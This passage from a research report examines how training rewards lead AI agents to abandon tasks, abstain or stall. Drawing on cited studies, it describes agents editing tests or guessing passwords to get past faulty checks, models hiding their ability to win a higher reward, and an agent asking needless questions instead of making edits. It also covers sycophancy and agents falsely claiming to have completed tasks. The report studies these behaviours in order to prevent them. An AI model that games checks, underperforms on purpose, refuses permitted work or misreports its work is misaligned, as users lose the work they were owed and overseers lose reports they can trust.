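| HotpotQA-Modified, easy | 62.7% | 63.2% | 53.0% |
| HotpotQA-Modified, hard | 21.0% | 20.3% | 9.6% |
| DeepMath, easy | 53.1% | 51.1% | 0.0% |

BigMath and DeepMath are math problem sets, and HotpotQA-Modified asks questions about documents, some of which the researchers had removed. The larger deduction had no visible effect on BigMath but eliminated nearly all correct answers on DeepMath. On HotpotQA-Modified, it eliminated more than half of the model's correct answers to hard questions and about a sixth of those to easy ones.

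Tan and colleagues leave open why the results differ so much, but Che and colleagues' account suggests an answer. On BigMath the model is usually right, so its many successes may have kept it trying even on hard problems where giving up would have earned a higher reward. On DeepMath it is right less than half the time, and its failures may have led it to give up even on problems it could solve.

The HotpotQA-Modified result looks most like what users describe. A model would pass a casual test if it still answered most easy questions but abstained on half of the hard ones it could have got right.

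### A legal model that ran out of room

*Better Call Reward* (Sahoo and Shenk, 2026) describes a model that stopped giving answers even though its training did not reward abstaining. Sahoo and Shenk trained Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no legal questions with a reward based on the number of citations, the amount of legal jargon and the length of the reply. They instructed the model to end with a line stating its answer, but the reward did not depend on whether the answer was right or whether the model gave one.

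Before training, 90% of the model's replies to 320 test questions included that line. Afterwards, only 11% did, and overall accuracy fell from 50% to 7%. The average reply grew from 107 words to 193. Sahoo and Shenk call this strategic abstention, and argue that a model has no reason to commit if its reward doesn't depend on commitment.

The researchers acknowledge a simpler explanation. They cut off every reply at 256 tokens, in training and in testing, but the reward kept increasing up to about 308 words, which would not fit within that limit. By the second half of training, replies averaged 250 tokens, so many probably ran out of space before reaching the answer line. Testing the trained model with a higher limit would show whether it had learned to avoid answers or just to write too much, but the researchers haven't done this.

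Only about 35 of the trained model's 320 replies contained an answer, and 66% of those were right, compared with 56% before training. On another set of questions, only one in five answers was right. The study is therefore weak evidence that a reward can teach a model to abstain, and better evidence that an output limit combined with a badly chosen reward can produce replies without an answer. Users would find such replies as useless as abstentions, but would probably complain about padding rather than laziness.

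### When length penalties cut useful work

Whether a length penalty gives a model a reason to quit depends on which attempts developers penalise. If they penalise every attempt, giving up is the better choice when success is unlikely enough. Suppose instead that success earns a reward of 1, quitting earns 0, and only successful attempts incur a penalty of c. A model that succeeds with probability p then earns p(1 − c) on average by trying, which is better than quitting for any chance of success, as long as c is less than 1. Limiting the penalty to correct answers therefore removes the reason to abandon hard tasks, but the model still gains by doing less work on tasks it can complete.

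In *Think Dense, Not Long*, Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) measured the harm done by a simple length penalty. The formula they analyse already applies the penalty only to correct answers. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on competition mathematics and tested it on school mathematics and on AIME, a much harder competition.

| Training | School mathematics: accuracy | Tokens used | AIME: accuracy | Tokens used |
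|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.2% | 1,683 | 21.9% | 12,158 |
| Without a length penalty | 85.1% | 1,921 | 25.0% | 11,202 |
| Simple length penalty | 76.1% | 421 | 23.3% | 10,160 |
| Peng and colleagues' version | 85.0% | 1,211 | 26.5% | 9,616 |

With the simple penalty, the model did worse on school mathematics than it had before any of this training. It had learned to stop thinking too soon on problems it could solve.

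Peng and colleagues blame two faults. First, the group average in group-relative training includes wrong answers, which receive no length penalty. If two of eight answers are right and average 1,500 tokens, the penalty in effect compares each of them with 375 tokens, so even the shorter one looks too long. Second, a fixed penalty per token ignores difficulty. If a hard problem needs 2,000 tokens and the penalty is 0.0005 points per token, a correct answer loses 1 point and scores 0, the same as a wrong one.

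The simple penalty lowered scores by 9 points on school mathematics and only 1.7 on AIME, although the second fault should do the most damage on the hardest problems. A likely reason is that all the attempts in a group may be right on an easy problem, so their rewards differ only because of length. If the training method then divides by the standard deviation of those rewards, even small differences in length have a large effect, and the model shortens its reasoning until it starts to make mistakes. For an agent, a length penalty would then do the most harm on routine work, such as adding the same date check to twelve forms.

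Peng and colleagues' version of the length penalty compares each correct answer's length only with that of other correct answers, and weakens the penalty when few attempts succeed. On school mathematics, it was as accurate as training without a penalty and used 37% fewer tokens. On AIME, it used 14% fewer tokens and was slightly more accurate.

Such adjustments don't always work. In *Learning When to Stop*, Ning, Kuo and Gomes (2025) trained a 1-billion-parameter model that reasons in internal states rather than words. They penalised length only when every answer in a group was right, and otherwise rewarded longer reasoning. One version used 53% fewer reasoning tokens with no loss of accuracy. Another used 62% fewer, but its accuracy fell from 51.4% to 48.1%. They had added the reward for longer reasoning because they found that the penalty alone, even when limited to correct answers, could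 still reduce accuracy as it shortened the reasoning.

The *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026) gives a more encouraging result for a model that predicts what a shopper will search for next. The training reward compared lengths only among predictions that had passed a quality check. Compared with training on quality alone, the typical reasoning shrank from 62 tokens to 14, and the quality score rose from 73.2% to 78.6%. Several parts of the reward changed at once, so the quality check may not account for all of the improvement.

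These studies measure how long a model reasons and how often it is right, not how often it abandons tasks. Answering wrongly after too little thought is different from stopping after five of twelve forms. It is closer to the skipped checks and unread files that users complain about.

### Abstention rewards that did not collapse

TIAR and a similar system, TruthRL, rewarded models for abstaining and reported fewer false answers without excessive refusals. Both deducted only 1 point for a mistake, so answering and abstaining score equally when a model is right half the time. Che and colleagues add that the training questions may have been easy enough, or come with enough reference material, for answering to score better than abstaining on average. In their simulation, a model that was right 55% of the time learned the best policy when the penalty for a mistake was 1 point, but declined every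 question when the penalty was 4.5 points.

They also avoided the collapse in language models by requiring an answer to every question and training a small add-on to estimate the model's confidence from its internal state, so that doubtful answers could be filtered out afterwards.

A few results are mixed. *Honesty Is a Race* cites a 2025 study by Mohamadi, Wang and Li in which excessive abstention was temporary under one penalty and permanent under a harsher one. One of Tan and colleagues' rewards lowered accuracy on easy DeepMath problems from 53% to 33%, even though in theory it never makes giving up the better choice. The reward may have been too small for answers the model was unsure of.

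The results suggest that a collapse is likely only if attempts lose points on average over the whole training set. That can't happen under pass-or-fail grading with no deduction, because a failed attempt loses no points. With a deduction, it can happen quite easily. On AA-Omniscience, a difficult factual test that deducts 1 point per mistake, only three of more than 36 leading models scored above zero when it came out in 2025, as Che and colleagues note. The test is harder than most of what people ask, and newer models may do better. But developers have a reason to choose hard tasks for training too, since under a simple right-or-wrong reward a model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all succeed.

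### From short questions to deployed agents

The models in these experiments had 1 to 8 billion parameters and gave one answer to one short question, whereas a coding agent may take hundreds of steps and can stop at any of them. In the clearest experiments, the model could decline with a single symbol or a fixed phrase, and Che and colleagues say that refusals in a model's own words remain untested. They also chose their mix of questions so that answering would lose points. Their result shows that the effect can happen, but doesn't establish whether it happens under the rewards companies use.

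Model size could matter in either direction. A larger model may be better at telling easy tasks from hard ones, which would keep losses on one kind from spreading to the other. The 7B model's recovery is consistent with this, but it is a single run, and that model collapsed as quickly as the small ones. But an agent's tasks can be hard to tell apart at the outset. A feasible bug fix and an impossible one may look the same until the agent has read the code, so an agent that learned to stop early on impossible fixes could easily do the same on feasible ones.

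The scale of the problem also differs. Collapsed models declined at least 99% of questions, while Fei and colleagues' research agents stopped prematurely in about one run in six. A developer would notice a full collapse within hours. If lenient scoring of abstention in training explains some of what users see, the effect is probably closer to the partial cases, such as the hard questions in HotpotQA-Modified or the 7B model after its recovery.

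The controllers in *Agents' Last Doubt* learned from realistic agent tasks, but their constant hand-offs were an unintended result of shortened trial runs, so they provide little evidence about penalties for failure. A fairer test would train the same agent twice on the same long tasks, once with a deduction for failed attempts and once without, and count how often each version quits tasks that it can complete when told to continue.

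## Can stopping be rewarded without rewarding laziness?

An easier way to stop should lead agents to hand back work they could have done if training rewards giving up too much. If training rewards stopping too little, most agents should use the easier way out only when they are stuck. Researchers have tested this on finished models by adding an exit option (an explicit way to stop and report a problem), and in training by rewarding abstention.

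### Exits added without retraining

In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen and colleagues took 102 solvable repair tasks and broke the software environment in twelve ways. The agent cannot fix six of these faults, such as a read-only file system, without outside help. Two go away if it retries, and the other four leave it something useful to do or report. An agent over-persists if it continues after its log contains enough evidence that it needs outside help. It hands off prematurely if it stops before that point or without retrying a temporary fault.

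Eight models attempted the broken tasks with ordinary tools, and again with an extra tool that ended the run and sent a report to a person. On tasks that needed outside help, the exit had a large effect:

| | Without the exit | With the exit |
|---|---|---|
| Ran until the harness stopped them | 34.0% | 6.7% |
| Average tool calls after sufficient evidence | 38.9 | 17.5 |
| Unsafe requests after that evidence | 3.89% | 0.68% |
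| Stopped before sufficient evidence | 1.34% | 0.85% |

The unsafe requests included guessing passwords and disabling tests. Premature handoffs did not increase, but the agent eventually had to stop on these tasks anyway. A false stop does more harm on a task that the agent could have finished. One of the temporary faults cleared after two failed calls. With the exit available, ten of the 816 runs with this fault ended in a handoff with no code written, and nine of those ten were among GPT-5.6 Terra's 102 runs.

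Terra's success rate across both temporary faults fell from 70.1% to 63.7%, a drop of 13 tasks out of 204. Terra would probably have fixed about six of the nine tasks it handed back, so false handoffs explain only about half of the drop. On undamaged tasks, the average success rate of the eight models rose by half a point. The exit made one model noticeably too quick to stop on one kind of fault, but otherwise did little harm.

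Gomez tested eight models from five companies on nine programming problems whose automatic checkers were faulty. An agent can get past a faulty checker by cheating, for example by editing the tests. The models cheated in 23.6% of runs when they had neither a reporting tool nor a written policy against cheating. The rate was 15.0% with the tool alone, 9.7% with the policy alone and 5.3% with both. The share of problems they really solved hardly changed, from 50.6% with neither to 52.5% with both.

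Agents filed 154 reports, and 153 of them named the real defect. We can't tell from the study how often agents would have called a sound problem broken, because Gomez gave them the reporting tool only on faulty problems and ran the nine sound ones without it. The study's most useful result may be that an agent can report a defect without abandoning the task. With both measures in place, Gemini 3.1 Pro filed a report in 53.3% of its runs, and its solve rate did not change.

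The third test, which is older, is *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025). It altered the tests of ordinary coding tasks so that they contradicted the instructions or each other, which meant an agent could pass only by cheating. On 349 bug-fixing tasks with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time, despite instructions to stop if it found the tests flawed. When models could end the run by flagging the task for a person, GPT-5's rate fell to 9% and the rate for OpenAI's o3 fell from 49% to 12%. The option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

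Zhong and colleagues call the performance loss on the original, solvable tasks "relatively small", but don't report how often models flagged those tasks. Some false stops also don't lower the number of solved tasks. If a model would have solved a task in one attempt out of three, flagging it usually leaves that number unchanged, but a user with good tests would still have wanted the attempt.

On a simpler set of programming problems, rewording the instructions cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% under the loosest wording to 1% under wording that told it to stop and explain any flawed test. The wording made no significant difference to success on the ordinary versions of these problems.

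These results support the view that agents persist partly because they have no acceptable way to stop. But none of the models was rewarded for using the exit, and training that rewards it could produce many more false stops.

### One task under four rewards

Four published designs try to reward stopping without rewarding laziness. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses fixed scores for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. *TIAR* lowers the reward for abstaining as the model gets better at a question. AWA-RL, the method in *To Answer or to Abstain* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026), does something similar with an estimate made before training. Che and colleagues remove abstention from training altogether.

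Suppose a model completes a task in 60% of its attempts. The designs would reward it as follows:

| Reward | Average for trying | For giving up | Break-even success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthRL | 0.20 | 0 | 50% |
| TruthRL with 0.5 points for abstaining | 0.20 | 0.50 | 75% |
| TIAR | 0.20 | −0.20 | 50% |
| AWA-RL, cautious setting | 0.60 | 0.40 | 50% |
| AWA-RL, recommended setting | 0.60 | 0.10 | 25% |
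| Che and colleagues' repair | 1.96 | 1.00 | None in training |

All the rewards favor trying except TruthRL with the extra half point, a variant that Wei and colleagues tested and rejected. The two AWA-RL rows omit a correction that can reverse the result.

### How many right answers a credit costs

TruthRL gives 1 point for a right answer, deducts 1 for a wrong one and gives 0 for abstaining. Wei and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on factual questions, with search results to consult, and varied the credit for abstaining:

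| Credit for abstaining | Break-even rate | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

This is the most direct evidence on whether more credit for abstaining brings more false stops. Raising the credit from −0.5 to 0 turned 8.6 answers in every 100 into abstentions but removed only 1.1 right answers. Raising it from 0 to 0.5 produced 9.7 more abstentions and removed 6.1 right answers. About one in eight new abstentions replaced a right answer after the first increase, compared with almost two in three after the second.

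The break-even formula predicts roughly this result. When the credit for declining rises from 0 to 0.5, the model should start to decline questions that it gets right 50% to 75% of the time. Of the answers it gave up, 63% were right, which is within that range.

When abstaining scored the same as a wrong answer, the model almost never abstained, getting 60.3% of the questions right and 39.5% wrong. The user with good tests, who loses 0.2 points on a failure, would value that model and the standard TruthRL model almost equally, at 0.52 and 0.53 points per question. The extra half point for abstaining would lower the value to 0.47. This user therefore loses nothing when abstaining earns zero points, but is clearly worse off with the extra half point.

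Wei and colleagues also checked whether abstention spread to school mathematics, which the training had not covered. The TruthRL model declined 2.7% of the problems and got 84.6% right. They trained a comparison model without rewards, by showing it "I don't know" as the correct answer to questions it had always got wrong. That model declined 91.3% of the problems and got 2.4% right. Teaching abstention by example can apparently create a far lazier model than rewarding it, which gives the imitation view some support.

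### Rewards that depend on ability

A fixed credit gives abstaining the same reward on an easy question as on a hopeless one. TIAR instead starts from a reward of 1 − 2p for abstaining, where p is the share of attempts in the group that succeed. The reward is 1 if every attempt fails, 0 if half succeed and −1 if all do. Trying earns 2p − 1 on average, so the break-even rate is still 50%, but the size of the incentive changes. On the 60% task, trying beats abstaining by 0.4 points, twice the margin under TruthRL.

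TIAR scores every abstention as 0, then adds 1 − 2p to its advantage. Varying the reward itself would also shift the group's average, which would weaken the signal from rare right answers to hard questions. If a group of eight responses contains three right answers, two wrong answers and three abstentions, p is 0.6. GRPO gives each abstention an advantage of −0.16, and TIAR lowers it to −0.36.

The results are mixed. On a large test of abstention, a Llama model trained with TIAR did better than one trained with TruthRL on 17 of 31 datasets, and was more accurate on 11 of 24. Each method had only one training run, so these results are hardly distinguishable from chance.

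AWA-RL is more relevant to users' complaints because Zhang and colleagues trained agents, which searched Wikipedia for up to 20 turns before answering. They first tried a fixed credit of 0.05 points for declining, with 1 point for a right answer and no penalty for a wrong one. The agent learned to decline 99.9% of questions, even though an agent trained the same way without the credit got 49.3% right.

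A reward of 0.05 for declining should favor declining only when an agent fails more than 95% of the time. Its larger effect probably came from dividing by the standard deviation, which also erased the size of Che and colleagues' penalties. The researchers compared attempts at each question in groups of 16. If 15 fail and one declines, the division gives the refusal an advantage of 3.87, the same as a right answer worth a full point would get among 15 failures. An agent that has not yet learned to search will have many groups like this.

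Zhang and colleagues prevented the collapse by first training an agent on 5,000 successful searches by a stronger model. Even with a fixed credit of 0.2 for stopping, that agent declined only 23.9% of questions. A credit that only makes a competent agent cautious can cause a collapse in one that can't yet do the work. The risk would be greater for a company that gives credit for stopping while its agents are still learning to use new tools.

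AWA-RL sets the reward for declining a question at 1 − p^γ, where p is the model's success rate on that question and γ is a "courage" factor between 0 and 1. The success rate is measured before this training, using a version of the model that never abstains. At γ = 1, declining the 60% task earns 0.4. At γ = 0.2, the value that worked best, it earns about 0.1. Declining takes much less work than searching, and the low γ is meant to offset that.

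| Agent that had practised first | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No credit for declining | 55.2% | 43.6% | 1.2% |
| Fixed credit of 0.2 | 48.8% | 27.3% | 23.9% |
| AWA-RL, γ = 0.2 | 52.9% | 27.9% | 19.2% |
| AWA-RL, γ = 1 | 45.8% | 15.9% | 38.3% |

The fixed credit and AWA-RL at γ = 0.2 gave almost the same share of wrong answers, but AWA-RL kept about four more right answers per 100. So a better-designed reward can reduce mistakes with fewer false stops.

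The correction for over-refusal is less convincing. For each batch, AWA-RL calculates an expected share of questions for the model to decline, equal to the average of 1 − p^γ. Suppose every question in a batch has a 60% success rate and γ is 1, so the expected share is 40%. If the model declines 70%, the reward for declining drops from 0.4 to −0.3, which is sensible. But if it declines only 10%, the reward rises to 0.85, which is more than the 0.6 it earns by trying. Training then pushes the model to decline questions it would usually get right.

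By the same formula, the two rewards are equal when the model declines about 27% of these questions, or 4% at γ = 0.2. Real batches also contain harder questions, and a model can meet the quota by declining those. But an abstention quota is an odd choice for an agent whose users complain that it quits.

Zhang and colleagues also warn that a reward tied to ability encourages a model to decline questions it is weak on, such as those about minority cultures or in less common languages. Users who write in those languages would then find the model lazier than other users do.

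### Leaving the threshold to the user

Che and colleagues' fix avoids having to choose how much credit to give for stopping. It requires the model to answer every question in training and filters out doubtful answers afterwards. A right answer earns 2 points. The model then gets up to 1 more point for accurate confidence, calculated as 1 minus the squared gap between its confidence and the result.

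On the 60% task, a model that tries and reports a confidence of 0.6 earns 2 × 0.6 + 1 − 0.24 = 1.96 on average. The nearest thing to giving up is to write a wrong answer on purpose and report a confidence of 0, which earns 1. Without the 2 points for being right, deliberate failure would still earn 1, but honest work would earn only 0.76. Che and colleagues prove that the weight on right answers must be greater than the weight on confidence. The larger deduction in Tan and colleagues' experiments broke this condition.

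The 1.5-billion-parameter model improved with the same mix of questions that had made models stop answering. In three runs, the share of answerable questions on which its confidence passed the threshold rose from 47% to about 80%, and its accuracy from 43% to 69%. In a single run, the 7-billion-parameter model ended with its confidence above the threshold on 98% of answerable questions and an accuracy of 94%.

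One model could serve both the user with good tests and the owner of a busy shop, as with the thresholds Kalai and colleagues proposed. If a user complained that the product gave up too easily, changing one number might fix the problem.

The experiments covered short factual questions, and the confidence came from the small add-on. Che and colleagues did not test whether a model can learn to state its confidence reliably in words, which it would need to do to tell a user how sure it is of a fix.

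### Hidden ability and careless work

Any reward that depends on a model's estimated ability can go wrong if the estimate is too low. Suppose a model could complete a task 60% of the time but deliberately fails often enough to be measured at 20%. Under AWA-RL with γ = 1, declining would then earn 0.8 and an honest attempt 0.6, so the model would gain from the deception. At γ = 0.2, declining would earn only 0.28. AWA-RL also treats any success rate below 5% as 5%, so at γ = 0.2 the base reward for declining can't exceed 0.45. Before the correction for over-refusal, declining this task would therefore earn less than an honest attempt, however badly the model did in the measurement.

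An honest model can have the same problem as it improves. If it succeeded 20% of the time before training and now succeeds 60% of the time, the old estimate makes the reward for declining too high. Wei and colleagues saw signs of this when they gave a full point for abstaining on questions that the model had failed in all 256 earlier tries. The share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones fell from 37.2% to 32.7%. They attribute the drop to an estimate that did not keep up with the model.

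TIAR re-estimates the model's ability in each group, which solves that problem but lets the model influence the estimate during training. A deliberate failure lowers the estimate, p, and makes the group's abstentions more attractive. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce this behavior, because the failed answer is penalized while the other answers benefit. A model would have to understand how its training works and be willing to lose points on one answer to help the rest.

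Carelessness is a more likely cause. If a length penalty makes a model rush and its success rate falls from 60% to 40%, TIAR goes from discouraging abstention by 0.2 to encouraging it by 0.2. The model then makes fewer attempts and has fewer chances to improve. If it stops trying altogether, TIAR can't help, because it makes no adjustment when a group contains no attempts.

Che and colleagues' repair gives the model no reason to hide its ability. Reporting a confidence of 0 on the 60% task would lower its score by 0.36 points. But a penalty for effort can again reward the model for giving up without trying. If the penalty is 0.15 points larger for a proper attempt than for a throwaway answer, the throwaway answer with an honest confidence of 0 scores higher whenever the chance of success is below about 13%. The user with good tests would lose little, because that is below their break-even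 rate of 17%. A larger penalty would favor throwaway answers on easier tasks too.

The fixed TruthRL reward doesn't measure ability, so a model gains nothing by hiding its ability. The reward's weak point is the grader, since a model could write a vague answer that the grader accepts as correct or as an abstention, whichever scores better.

### Long tasks

Most of these rewards assume one question and one answer, but Liu and colleagues point out that an agent's critical actions often can't be undone. This limits Che and colleagues' repair, which works for a doubtful bug fix that software can withhold after the agent writes it, but not for a database the agent has already deleted.

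A single success rate for the whole task also becomes misleading. Suppose an agent completes a long task in 60% of runs, but in one run it loses access to a file it needs and its chance of success drops to 5%. It should stop and report the problem. TIAR would still discourage stopping, because the group of runs succeeds 60% of the time. Davidov and colleagues' rule for stopping partway handles the changing odds better. But their penalty for drifting from the original model doesn't cover the decision to stop, so it could not prevent a model from stopping too often.

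All-or-nothing scoring causes more trouble as tasks get longer. An agent with a 90% chance of completing each of twelve forms correctly gets them all right only 28% of the time. Under TruthRL's scores it should therefore decline the whole job, even though it would complete almost eleven forms correctly on average. If the developer scored each form separately, trying would earn an average of 0.8 points per form, and the agent would do the work.

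With partial credit, an agent may do the ten easy forms and leave the two that matter most. Some work, such as moving a database, is worthless until the last part is done. But partial credit would give an agent that gets stuck after five forms a reason to save them and report that it is stuck.

A grader should also require evidence before it rewards an agent for stopping. Chen and colleagues wrote rules for what counts as enough evidence of each fault. A claim that a software package is missing must be backed by an error when the program tries to load it and a failed attempt to install it. A claim that a connection is lost must be backed by three failures in a row, because the temporary version of the fault ends after two. If a reward for stopping depended on such evidence, an agent would have to do some work to earn it and would get nothing for claiming without support that a task is impossible.

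The rules work because the researchers broke the tasks themselves and knew what was wrong. A company could do the same in training and mix in undamaged versions of the tasks, so that an agent that always stops would score badly on those. This would be harder with tasks collected from real users. The evidence also falls short of proof, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. An agent could run a command that is sure to fail just to collect the error message.

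The report an agent leaves also needs checking. Chen and colleagues had a model judge 3,149 of the reports from their experiment. Nearly all named the obstacle and the help required, but 35.7% did not fully describe what the agent had already done or checked. A grader that checked only for a correct diagnosis would give full credit to a report that forces the next person to start again.

A developer could also give no credit for stopping and instead score what happens after the agent gets help. Chen and colleagues tried the first half of this with Qwen3-Coder-30B, which seldom used the exit. When the model handed off correctly, a script removed the obstacle and the model carried on. Adding a monitor that reminded the model of the evidence it had collected raised the share of correct handoffs from 16.3% to 42.5% and the share of completed repairs from 7.6% to 21.8%. The success rate on undamaged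 tasks barely changed, from 50.3% to 49.0%.

A training reward based on this could give 1 point for a finished task and subtract 0.1 for each request for help. An agent that finishes 60% of unblocked tasks would average 0.6 points on them by working alone and 0.5 by asking for help first. On a blocked task, it would average 0.5 by asking and get nothing by continuing alone. It would therefore gain by asking only when it was stuck, and it would still have to do the work afterwards. None of these studies trained an agent this way, and the penalty would be hard to set. If it were zero, the agent would lose nothing by asking "should I continue?" after every form.

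## How a complaint could be traced to a reward

The rewards in those experiments are public, but users complain about agents whose rewards are secret. To show that a secret reward made an agent quit, someone has to start from the complaints and rule out other explanations.

### From 200 complaints to twelve

Suppose a company has 200 complaints that its coding agent stopped before the work was finished, each with a log of the session. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) It could narrow them down like this:

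| What the company does | Complaints left | Likely reason the others drop out | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats each task ten times | 120 | Bad luck or missing details | Anyone with the files |
| Uses the same model with an earlier harness and high effort | 70 | Product settings | Outsiders, if old versions are available |
| Checks that the task is feasible and the model able | 45 | Stopping was sensible | Anyone with the files |
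| Compares the model before and after reinforcement learning | 30 | Imitation or earlier training | The developer |
| Looks up how the grader scored similar stops | 18 | Something else in that stage | The developer |
| Changes that score and retrains | 12 | The score was not the cause | The developer |

The company keeps a complaint only if the agent quits early in at least three of the ten new runs. An agent that quits a task early one time in ten would do so only 7% of the time, so many of the 80 complaints the company drops may be accurate.

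On 50 of the remaining 120 tasks, the problem disappears when the model runs with the earlier harness and high effort. The product settings are therefore part of the cause, but training may still have taught the model to hand work back when it reasons less.

A programmer then checks that each task is possible, and the agent tries each one ten more times with an instruction to keep going. The company keeps the 45 tasks that the agent completes at least twice, a success rate of at least 20%, because the user with good tests wants an attempt whenever the chance of success is above 17%.

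The next comparison needs checkpoints, the copies of a model that a developer saves during training. On 15 tasks, the checkpoint from before reinforcement learning quits as often as the finished model, so reinforcement learning didn't create the habit. Anthropic has compared checkpoints in a similar way. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi quotes Anthropic's account of grading 1,000 transcripts from partly trained and finished versions of that model for refusals and low helpfulness. Staff also checked by hand where scores had fallen sharply between checkpoints.

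For 18 of the remaining 30 tasks (60%), the training records show that stopping earned 0.3 points on similar tasks and trying earned −0.1 on average. That percentage means little without a comparison to the tasks that the agent finishes without trouble. If the grader also rewarded stopping more than trying on 60% of those, the reward would not explain why the agent quits some tasks and finishes others. Suppose the company checks and finds that the grader did so on only 20% of the finished tasks.

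Finally, the company returns to the earlier checkpoint and trains it twice, once with the old reward and once without the credit for stopping. The agent again quits all 18 tasks when trained with the old reward, but only six when trained without the credit. The company needs the repeat with the old reward because training results can vary a good deal by chance, and several repeats of each would be better.

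The company can conclude that the credit for stopping caused the quitting behind 12 of the 200 complaints. It can't conclude that rewards explain only 6% of the agent's laziness, because some of the complaints that dropped out may also involve a reward, and most users who run into the problem never complain. It also doesn't know yet whether the new reward is better, because without the credit the agent may falsely report success on tasks it can't do.

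### How far outsiders can get

An outsider would have to stop at 45 complaints, which either a faulty reward or imitation could explain equally well. Even that is difficult, because repeating an agent's task requires the same files, and any websites or services the agent used must be in the same state as before.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, worked on this at OpenAI using coding sessions from the company's own staff. They replayed the end of each session and had a second model simulate the results of the agent's tool calls. When the simulation used the original log, the code as it stood at the time and other aids, another model mistook it for the real session 49.5% of the time, about as often as by guessing. Without those aids, it did so 11.6% of the time. An outsider with only a user's complaint would have none of these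 aids.

A replay can also make a failure look much rarer than it is. Williams and colleagues used replayed ChatGPT conversations to forecast how often GPT-5.4 would use its browser as a calculator while pretending to search the web. They forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, apparently mainly because the replay differed from the product.

Dates can also mislead, so a rise in complaints after a release is weak evidence against the new model. According to gu-log's *17,871 Thinking Blocks Later* (2026), all the bad measures in the Laurenzo audit pointed to 8 March, and signs of frustration in the user's prompts rose from 5.8% to 9.8%. The audit found a change to Claude Code that seemed to match the date perfectly, but that change only hid Claude's reasoning. Williams and colleagues found that the typical kind of misbehavior varied more from week to week under one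 model than from one model to the next.

### Behavior that companies traced to training

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it sycophantic. The model flattered ChatGPT users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which sometimes favor agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the influence of its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

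OpenAI began restoring the previous version three days after it finished releasing the update. If the flattery stopped when OpenAI removed the update, the update caused it, but that doesn't show that the ratings did. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each change may have contributed. OpenAI did not report retraining the model without the ratings. Earlier that week, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

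OpenAI's tests before the release had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but no test measured sycophancy. A company that doesn't count how often its model stops early could release a lazy model in the same way.

After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that it was overfamiliar. A check of its verbal habits found that ChatGPT was using the word "goblin" 175% more often. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how OpenAI later traced the habit to a reward. ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the uses of "goblin", or about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

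The instructions for the Nerdy personality asked for playful language, so they alone could have caused the mentions of goblins and gremlins. OpenAI therefore compared training outputs that mentioned either creature with outputs for the same tasks that didn't. The reward for the Nerdy style scored outputs with the creatures higher in 76.2% of the datasets. Mentions of the creatures also rose during training by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions, although OpenAI applied the reward only when those instructions were present.

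This is the fullest published trace from a complaint to a reward, but it lacks a retraining test that isolates the reward's effect. OpenAI both removed the reward and filtered the training data, and GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. The habit also spread beyond the setting where it was rewarded, so a developer investigating laziness who checked only the scores for tasks an agent quits could miss a reward for stopping on quite different tasks.

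Developers sometimes find a faulty reward themselves. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that some training tasks began at a login screen but didn't give the model a password. The reward encouraged the model to guess common passwords, and the habit spread to tasks without this flaw. In a test on such tasks, all of Anthropic's models tried to guess a password in every run. Anthropic removed the faulty tasks from later training runs. Guessing is the opposite of laziness, because the model should have stopped and asked for the password.

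### A coding agent that asked instead of editing

One published case concerns laziness. Cursor trains its own coding model, Composer, partly on how users respond to it. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made. Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written.

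Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but under this reward, asking never became the worse choice. Composer would therefore have made fewer and fewer edits if Cursor had not noticed the problem in its monitoring and changed the reward to stabilize the editing rate.

Composer also learned to send invalid tool calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor had been discarding training examples that contained such calls, so these failures weren't penalized. Training can't directly reinforce discarded examples, but it did penalize other failed responses to those tasks, which probably made the invalid calls relatively more common. Cursor now counts invalid calls as failures.

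This is the best evidence that a commercial reward has produced needless hand-backs. ai-beat's *the agent learns to dodge* (2026) rightly stresses that the behaviour arose in a live product rather than in a laboratory with a contrived reward. However, Cursor found the problem through monitoring, not complaints. It also does not report how many of the postponed edits Composer could have made correctly, so some of the questions may have been sensible.

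Jackson and colleagues write that Composer recognized it wouldn't be punished for code it didn't write, but it's hard to establish from Composer's behavior what it recognized. OpenAI discusses a similar problem on its alignment blog. If researchers teach a model that the grader prefers a certain coding style and the model adopts it, the model may be trying to please the grader, or it may have inferred that users like the style too. When abstaining carries little penalty, training can reinforce needless questions even in a model that knows nothing about its grader, so this explanation doesn't depend on the model's motive.

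Cursor can release a new version of Composer every five hours, so it can try out a changed reward quickly. Such frequent releases make it harder for users to trace a complaint to a reward, because someone who repeats a failed task the next morning may be using a different model.

### How often companies find needless questions and false reports

OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) includes "Requesting Unnecessary Confirmations" among the behaviors it estimates from past ChatGPT conversations. Williams and colleagues call this confirmation hacking and give rates from real use:

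| Per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Needless request for confirmation or clarification | 45.0 | 17.6 |
| False claim to have completed the task | 256.0 | 259.1 |
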